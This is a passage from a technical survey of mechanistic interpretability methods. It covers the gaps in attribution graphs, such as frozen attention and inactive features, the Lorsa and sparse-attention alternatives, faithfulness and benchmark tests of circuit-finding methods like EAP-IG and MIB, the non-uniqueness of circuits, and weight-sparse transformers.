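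Choosing neurons over learned features therefore mostly replaces one kind of gap with another. A complete set of neurons leaves no remainder, but the roles of thousands of those neurons are unknown or only partly known. Learned features are often easier to label, but they leave a remainder, and some may not correspond to anything the model computes.

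## What attribution graphs omit without an error node

Error nodes mark the places where a transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP layer's output. But attribution graphs also leave out why attention heads attend to particular positions and why some features stay inactive, and neither omission produces an error node. A graph can therefore have high replacement and completeness scores and still lack the step that determines the answer.

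### Frozen attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for this prompt, edges run directly from features for the first "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, and to the logit of "Sally". The graph shows that the model copied an earlier word, but not why it copied that word rather than, say, "visiting". The likely reason is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier and the prompt ends with "Aunt" again, but no edge represents this match.

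The match is missing because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed when they build the graph. In a made-up example, a "Sally" feature has an activation of 5, a head's copying matrices convert each unit of activation into 2 on the "Sally" logit, and the head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first "Sally". The edge is then 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8. With only 0.05 of the head's attention there, the edge would have been 0.5, and the model might well have given another answer. Yet the attention weight is only a factor in the edge, with no node or inputs of its own, and the full 8 counts in both scores as influence from a feature. If the feature gets all its input from the token "Sally" and an error node adds 0.5 to the logit, the replacement score is 8 / 8.5 = 0.94 and the completeness score is 0.97.

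The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. The researchers asked Haiku what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph for the answer "B", the main source is a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", and there are more direct paths from the token "B". Nothing in the graph shows how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers investigated manually and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that the answer depends on them. They could only guess how these features guide attention.

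Freezing attention keeps the edges linear but limits which prompts the graphs can explain. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which the attention patterns were not the interesting part, but they also found many prompts for which freezing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". It can also leave gaps in an otherwise informative graph. In the graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG", and the researchers suspect that the word acts mainly on attention.

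Researchers still use this design in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* freezes attention patterns, and so does *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The attention patterns may be the most important part of such models, since they affect which passages the answer draws on.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

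*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to cover attention. A head's attention weights come from a score for each position it could read from. The score is xᵀWy, where x is the residual stream at the position that is reading, y is the residual stream at the position it might read from, and W combines the head's query and key matrices.

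The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream, so they could write x and y as sums of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the score gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms that involve a constant or an error

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the reading position, gⱼ is the strength of feature j at the other position, and the v's are the features' directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features to the score. If an "Aunt" feature has strength 3 at the end of the prompt, a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has strength 2 at "Sally", and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*, after the query and the key.

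Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry each edge. In a standard graph, an edge adds up all the routes through attention heads between two features, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, four layers allow 13⁴ = 28,561 sequences. They avoided this by using SAE features at every layer as nodes, so that each edge spans only one layer and its attention part splits into one term per head. However, some influence now passes through the original MLP layers, so the edges are no longer linear and may apply only to the given prompt.

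On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method recovers two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles that come before names. These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally".

To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the attention scores of selected heads. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, probably because later heads compensate, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

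The method made less progress on the multiple-choice question. It showed that certain heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C, and the results supported their account. But they could not work out how the model identifies 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features depend on features for 1945 and for the end of World War II, but the graph now has error nodes in place of the decisive step, which is how information from the question reaches the option.

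Knowing which heads carry an edge can matter even when two graphs contain similar features. Haiku answers "Yes" when a prompt asks whether a banana is yellow and "No" when it asks whether a banana is red. A feature for plausible properties is active in the first case and one for discordant statements in the second, but both get strong input from fairly similar features on the word "banana". The clearest difference is that one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another group does when it doesn't, which a graph that adds up the heads would have hidden. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in just the queries of these heads, the answer changed to "No".

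QK attributions explain a head's attention scores, but the attention weight on one position also depends on the scores at the others. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4 and the only other position has a score of 2. "Sally" then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 0.88 of the attention. If the other score rises to 4, this share falls to 0.5, although every term in the score for "Sally" is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find which of these positions matter.

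They also left the effect of word order to future work. If a text mentions several people with titles, the heads at "Sally" should attend to the nearest title. In many models, positional information enters the attention calculation directly rather than through the residual stream, so residual stream features cannot fully account for this effect.

### Learned replacements for attention layers

Studying the original heads one at a time can mislead researchers if a head does several jobs or if several heads share one. This is called *attention superposition*, by analogy with superposition in neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a replacement for attention layers trained to separate the jobs. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in an attention layer with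 about 6,000, of which only the 64 most active contribute at any token. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction, so researchers can study it like a feature that has its own attention pattern.

About a quarter of the learned heads correspond to parts of several original heads. For example, one helps the model repeat "you" after a word that "you" followed earlier, and two original heads contribute to it almost equally. In an automated test of how well descriptions of the units predict their activity, Lorsa heads did better than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

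Lorsa simplifies what each head copies much more than it simplifies why the head attends where it does. He et al. tried smaller query and key matrices, but performance dropped, so they kept the original size and had groups of 64 Lorsa heads in the Pythia model share the same matrices. This sharing makes it harder to understand each head separately. They also looked for pairs in which one Lorsa head supplies information for another's query or key, but their early attempts failed. The two steps in the Aunt Sally example form such a pair.

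Lorsa also has gaps that resemble those of SAEs. It leaves a reconstruction error that correlates with the error of SAEs trained on the same layers, and most of its heads are inactive. Because it replaces one layer at a time, it can also miss an interaction across several layers.

The same research group, OpenMOSS, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers. *Llamascopium*, the page for the group's software library, dates these *complete replacement models* to February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a public tool that builds graphs from them for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention has its own nodes in these graphs, and each node lists the feature pairs that contributed most to where the head attends, so the graph itself includes an explanation of attention. However, Lorsa only approximates the attention layers, so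 using it introduces errors in a part of the network that a standard attribution graph takes directly from the intact model.

Researchers can also simplify attention by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90 per cent of an average edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried a connection that involved more than forty in the ordinary model. However, these simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may compute the same answer differently.

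### Features that stay inactive

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, but a feature can also matter because something suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in how Haiku handles questions about people, where features for familiar people and other known entities suppress "can't answer" features.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2 and gets an input of 5 from any question about a person. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the feature is active and appears in the graph. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan add −4. The total of 1 is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive and missing from the graph, along with the −4 edge that explains why the model answered. Neither score falls, because an inactive feature contributes nothing to the output. The same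 mechanism can be involved in hallucinations, in which case researchers need to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph by hand, but they first have to find it among tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and examined the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This requires a good guess about which contrast matters. They suggest a more automatic method, ablating active features and checking which inactive ones turn on. Removing one feature at a time could still miss a case where either of two features alone can suppress a third, just as ablating single components can miss backups.

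Studying the replacement model's weights across many prompts does not avoid the problem. Some large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no practical effect. Researchers can filter these out by checking which features are active together, but this also removes connections through which one feature consistently suppresses another.

### Pruned graphs and simplified diagrams

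Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for a set share of it, 80 per cent by default. They then keep the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

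The scores can include what pruning removes if researchers count deleted nodes as errors. These are the results for an acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", whose correct continuation is "SG":

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default threshold, a weighted average of 70 per cent of a node's input comes from non-error nodes that remain in the graph. The rest comes from error nodes and deleted nodes.

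The diagrams in many of the published explanations are even simpler and have no scores. The researchers select parts of a pruned graph and group related features into *supernodes*, treating each group as a single node with one label. For example, the acronym diagram groups three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, because only the first letter matters there. Some groups are looser, such as the one for Michael Jordan, which includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

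Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left these diagrams unscored because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise an addition prompt as a maths problem. They leave measuring how much information this simplification loses to future work. Until then, readers cannot tell from a diagram how much of the answer its boxes account for.

### Testing graphs against the intact model

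A graph's edges are hypotheses about the intact model. A replacement model is *mechanistically faithful* if it responds to interventions as the intact model does. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee this, because a transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data by a different method than the MLP uses, and fail to match the MLP on other inputs.

The researchers therefore tested their graphs by changing features in the intact model. For example, the graph for "36 + 59" has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size paths remained mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the claim that the paths are separate. The specific wrong answers are harder to interpret. If the remaining digit replaced the suppressed one, suppressing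 the 6 would produce an answer ending in 8, from 9 + 9, as it did. Suppressing the 9 would produce one ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

These tests are less demanding than they look. The researchers held attention patterns at their original values during the intervention, so the tests cannot reveal effects that work through attention. If feature A feeds directly into feature B, suppressing A is also almost certain to change B as predicted, because the edge and the intervention use the same weights. Only indirect effects, such as B's effect on a third feature, seriously test the graph. The researchers also typically changed whole supernodes and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output too little. They suspect this is because their features only partly capture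 the model's mechanisms.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph, measured how much the activations of later features changed, and compared these changes with the graph's influence values. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs of features in the same order. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which connections matter most. However, the comparison uses absolute values, so it does not test whether a graph correctly predicts increases and decreases.

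Another test compared the whole local replacement model with the intact model. The researchers made the same change in both and compared how the activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between them.

The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer. The directions drifted apart gradually, but the sizes of the shifts could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model freezes layer normalisation's rescaling, which would otherwise respond to the change. Transcoders with more features had better replacement and completeness scores but did slightly worse on this test, so a higher score is not evidence of greater mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a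 very coarse level, and that their predictions are much worse many layers after a change than a few layers after it.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication, supports the claim that cross-layer transcoders can uncover interesting structure in a language model. But it also reports hints that sparse replacement models may differ in how they break down a mechanism.

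In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal and based on their own judgement, and satisfying insight is a much lower standard than a complete account. Ameisen and colleagues report that even in the successful cases, the circuits they describe typically include only some of the graph's non-error nodes.

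## Experiments on models built to be checked

Nobody has a complete list of the parts that GPT-2 small uses to pick out an indirect object, so researchers can't calculate what share of them a proposed circuit misses. They can calculate it for a model whose mechanism they specified themselves. Suppose the known circuit has 10 edges, and a search method returns 12 edges, 8 of which belong to the known circuit. The method missed two edges, so its *recall* is 8/10 = 0.8. Its *precision* is 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

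### Models with a known circuit

Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights that carry it out, without any training. Every step of the program has a known place in the network. But compiled weights don't look much like trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, so a method that works on compiled models may still fail on models with superposition.

InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that researchers trained to implement a given program with a specified circuit. The training uses interchange interventions, which swap a chosen part's activations between inputs. It rewards the network when a swap changes the answer as it would in the program, and penalises any influence from parts outside the circuit. The weights come from gradient descent, as in an ordinary model, but the researchers decide in advance what each part should do.

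Even a known circuit can be hard to write down as a list of edges. InterpBench specifies which nodes belong to the circuit, and a node that stays in the circuit still influences every later part it feeds into. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted ten of these circuits into lists of edges. One published graph had 30 edges, but they needed 587 to reproduce what the circuit computes.

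They then ran several search methods on the ten models and made each method return a circuit the same size as the known circuit. To score a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with activations from other prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. Circuits from EAP-IG did so 99.7 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Plain attribution patching (EAP) was less reliable, averaging 26 per cent on one task and 59 per cent on another.

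On nine of the ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model slightly more often, on average, than the built-in circuit did, so at least some of them must differ from the built-in circuit. Even near-perfect agreement with the model's answers is not evidence that a method has found the right edges.

Known mechanisms can also reveal errors in learned features. *Circuit Tracing* had acknowledged that cross-layer transcoders might shorten a computation that the model performs in several steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the transcoders can turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits. This sum matches the model's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate steps.

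### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), lets researchers compare methods on the same models, prompts and replacement activations. Its circuit track has four tasks: naming the indirect object, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. Four of its five models are ordinary pretrained models with no known correct circuit: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues trained the fifth, following InterpBench, to solve the indirect-object task with a known circuit.

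For the ordinary models, the benchmark uses normalised faithfulness, F, which is 1 when the circuit's margin equals the model's. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges upwards, so that its score doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off. If F(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

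with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the *circuit performance ratio*, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the *circuit-model distance*, rewards circuits that behave like the model, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Suppose one method's circuits have an F of 1.5 at every size and another's have an F of 0.9. The first method wins on CPR, 1.5 to 0.9, but the second wins on CMD, 0.1 to 0.5. Researchers who want to describe everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer, need CMD.

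On the model with a known circuit, the score is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the benchmark in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. These are some of the scores, with the competition's entries in the last three rows:

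| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| EAP with activations from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
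| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Hybrid ensemble | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | – |
| Stable-edge selection | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Whole-path scoring | – | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

The hybrid ensemble averages the edge scores of three kinds of attribution patching and a version of edge pruning. Stable-edge selection repeats the scoring on resampled prompts and drops edges whose estimated effect switches between helping and hurting. This method had some of the best CMD scores in the competition but did much worse than the older methods on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Whole-path scoring rates complete routes from the input to the output instead of single edges.

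None of the competition's entries has a score on the known circuit, so their gains have been shown only for reproducing behaviour. Results from the older methods give some reason to assess this separately from finding the correct edges. EAP with average activations ranks the known edges better than one version of EAP-IG does, yet its circuits match GPT-2 small's margins far less closely. One trained model is too little evidence for a general conclusion, but even the best AUROC, 0.81, means that the method ranks a true edge below a false one about one time in five.

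In 2026, Arora and colleagues ran RelP, the method they had used to rank neurons, on the benchmark's five Llama tasks. Compared with the methods in the original benchmark, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding parts that lower the right answer's logit. These parts have large effects, so the method includes them in its small circuits, where they push F well below 1. The objection is fair for small circuits, but leaving such parts out altogether would be worse for explaining what the model does. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the hybrid ensemble reached a CPR of 2.43, so its circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than the full model did.

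### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Counting missed edges makes sense only if there is one right circuit to compare with. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this assumption in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

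They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork by itself, and found 85 that always gave the network's answer. For each circuit, they listed all the consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading is consistent if computing with the gates always gives the same values as running the neurons and then translating their activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

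One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts every activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if she sets the threshold at 1.5. Either interpretation can be part of a correct formula for XOR, provided she can interpret the later neurons consistently with it.

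The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that correspond to each formula's intermediate steps. They tested the candidate alignments with interchange interventions and found 159 with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula. So this test, too, could not determine which algorithm the network uses or where it runs.

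When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

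A two-input gate has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so testing its behaviour rules out few explanations. When the researchers trained networks to compute more gates at once, up to four, the number of explanations fell. A language model handles far more inputs, which might reduce the number further. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

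Whether explanations need to be unique depends on their purpose. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute over distributed alignment search, in which critics warned that swapping activations can switch on pathways that are dormant in normal runs, so the resulting explanation may misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the method's explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

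People who want to know how the network really works need a stricter test than choosing the smallest circuit, because several circuits can tie for smallest, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. Méloux and colleagues suggest following causal abstraction more closely by requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify each omission causally. They also suggest testing each explanation against several criteria. Under either approach, researchers would have to defend leaving any part of the network unexplained.

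### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers usually use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. Geng and colleagues tested whether this leads them to the better one. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit can match the model better just by including more of it, and took two measurements of each:

- *Faithfulness*, on 100 prompts. In the main analysis, this is the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
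- *Held-out agreement*, on 100 other prompts. This is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, including the model's mistakes, when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from other prompts.

Suppose circuit A agrees with the model on 95 per cent of the new prompts and circuit B on 90 per cent, but B has higher faithfulness. The researchers call such a pair *misranked*.

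The experiments used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits in pretrained language models: naming the indirect object, completing a year so that it is later than another, completing the documentation of a Python function, and forming an acronym. On the year task, they counted correct answers instead of agreement with the model.

Their first experiment used no search method. They replaced part of each known or published circuit, from one component up to 75 per cent of the circuit, with components from outside it, then compared the altered circuits with each other. When the faithfulness test also took its replacement activations from other prompts (resampling), it misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs on the four language-model tasks and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent on InterpBench. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4 per cent on the year task, and the circuits it wrongly ranked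 higher scored 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

Zero ablation could also rank an altered circuit above a built-in one. On one InterpBench task, it did so in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and the altered circuits it favoured agreed with the model 61.3 points less often, on average, than the built-in ones. Resampling did much better in comparisons with built-in circuits, misranking at most 9.3 per cent of them on any InterpBench task, and the average loss in agreement never exceeded 0.34 points.

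In the second experiment, the researchers compared circuits from four search methods on the four language-model tasks. Edge-SP, like edge pruning, trains a gate for every edge. Each cell gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, how many percentage points of held-out performance the favoured circuit lost on average:

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
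| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would give the worse circuit at most half the time. Under resampling, choosing by faithfulness is clearly better than that, but it still gives the worse circuit in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. The losses are small, however, at two points or less on average. For EAP-IG circuits under mean ablation, the rate is 46.2 per cent, hardly better than choosing at random. Scoring circuits by their logits or by the probability of the right answer produced similar rates.

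Some disagreement is unsurprising, because whether a change in probabilities flips an answer depends on how close the options were as well as on the size of the change. Geng and colleagues propose another cause, which they call *context distortion*. When researchers replace the signals from outside a circuit, the parts inside it receive different inputs and compute different outputs.

Suppose a head in the circuit responds only if its total input exceeds 2. In the intact model, it gets 1 from another part of the circuit and 2 from a part outside the circuit, so it responds. On another prompt, the outside part gives −1. If that value replaces the 2, the total is 0 and the head does not respond. A circuit whose parts happen to work with the inserted values can therefore get a higher faithfulness score without describing the model better.

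To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs in which the favoured circuit lost at least half a point and the misranking also appeared on the held-out prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the connections outside them to their values in the intact model. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically a single group leading into one node.

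The result supports context distortion as a contributing cause, but less strongly than 96 per cent would suggest, because the search could try up to 50 sets per pair and needed only one to work. The largest sets restored 80 per cent of the groups, so little of the original ablation remained. Restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not compute by itself, which is why Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits. The cases with small restorations are more informative because they suggest that some circuits depend on a few outside signals. Descriptions of those circuits should mention these signals, even if they only keep the circuit's parts working properly.

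The held-out measure also replaces signals from outside the circuit, and a circuit can match the model's answers through a different mechanism. The study therefore shows that faithfulness can favour a circuit with worse behaviour, but it does not show which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can also limit the number of connections in a model and let it learn its own circuits, rather than specifying a circuit in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept from all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has few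 connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The nodes were much smaller than attention heads: individual neurons, channels inside a head, and coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. Every nonzero weight between two nodes was an edge. To prune the model, they trained an on-off gate for each node and replaced the activations of switched-off nodes with their averages.

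One circuit closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark and so detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key. Its query at the last position is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
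3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single mark.

This account explains why the head attends where it does, which a standard attribution graph does not. The circuit is almost sufficient for the task, and across the tasks, ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance. But the two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which this circuit uses only 9, and the description does not cover what the other 32 do.

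A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If so, very long lists should cause mistakes, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The researchers confirmed that the full model fails on long nested lists. They also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

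This circuit is much harder to separate from the rest of the model. Its six main channels have 283 edges to other parts. The simplified description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which together have another 1,217 edges. For a third task, tracking whether a variable is a set or a string, the researchers could give only a rough two-step account.

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers have had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

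The circuits also fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing. Good scores were much harder to get when the researchers replaced the omitted nodes with values from random inputs instead of averages. Causal scrubbing also requires that nodes with the same claimed meaning on two inputs be interchangeable, but this held only for some tasks.

A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found more serious problems with the pruning. It trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. It then tested pruning on a nonsense task in which the correct next word is "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this rule. The real task of choosing between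 "he" and "she" needed only about 10 nodes, but pruning could evidently assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

Some nodes also changed roles when the rest of the model was removed. In one circuit, a node signalled whether a sentence was a question, but in the intact model its activation at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that. In another, the head that looked up a name attended equally to every word, but in the intact model it attended strongly to the name.

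The clearest failure was on a simplified indirect-object task, in which the model chooses "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits used this shortcut, but the intact model does not rely on it. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 81 per cent, while those circuits gave it almost none.

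These experiments used zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits than the mean ablation in OpenAI's work, so OpenAI's original circuits may be more faithful. The replication's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. It does not establish whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a stricter test.

### How far the results carry over

If a method fails on a model with a known mechanism, that is a good reason to distrust it elsewhere, since these models are usually simpler than ordinary ones. Success on such a model is weaker evidence that the method will work on others. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 18.0 per cent of the pairs of discovered circuits on Geng and colleagues' four language-model tasks, compared with 8.7 per cent on InterpBench. EAP-IG's circuits agreed almost perfectly with the InterpBench models, but their agreement with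 the pretrained model on the Python documentation task was only 34.5 per cent. The published circuit for that task scored 34 per cent, so the method is not the only cause of the low agreement. The tasks and circuit sizes also differ between the two groups, but there is no sign that InterpBench understates how well the methods work.

It is unclear whether dense models use mechanisms similar to those in sparse models. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and that long nested lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability. Similar mechanisms could explain both findings, but different mechanisms could also produce the same errors.

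The researchers tested the connection more directly with *bridges*, learned maps that translate activations between a dense model and a sparse model at each layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could start in one model and finish in the other with little change in the output. They then changed the sparse model's node that distinguishes single from double quotation marks and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task, predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect.

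These results, which the researchers call preliminary, show that a direction found through the sparse model can control the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers could be explained one at a time, which was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model.

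Gao and colleagues expect sparse training to be too inefficient to produce or fully explain the most capable models. They propose training a sparse model with bridges to a dense model on a narrow set of prompts, such as those involving deception or refusal. By design, the sparse model would not explain the parts of the dense model that matter only on other prompts.

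## Proofs and bit counts that measure the unexplained part

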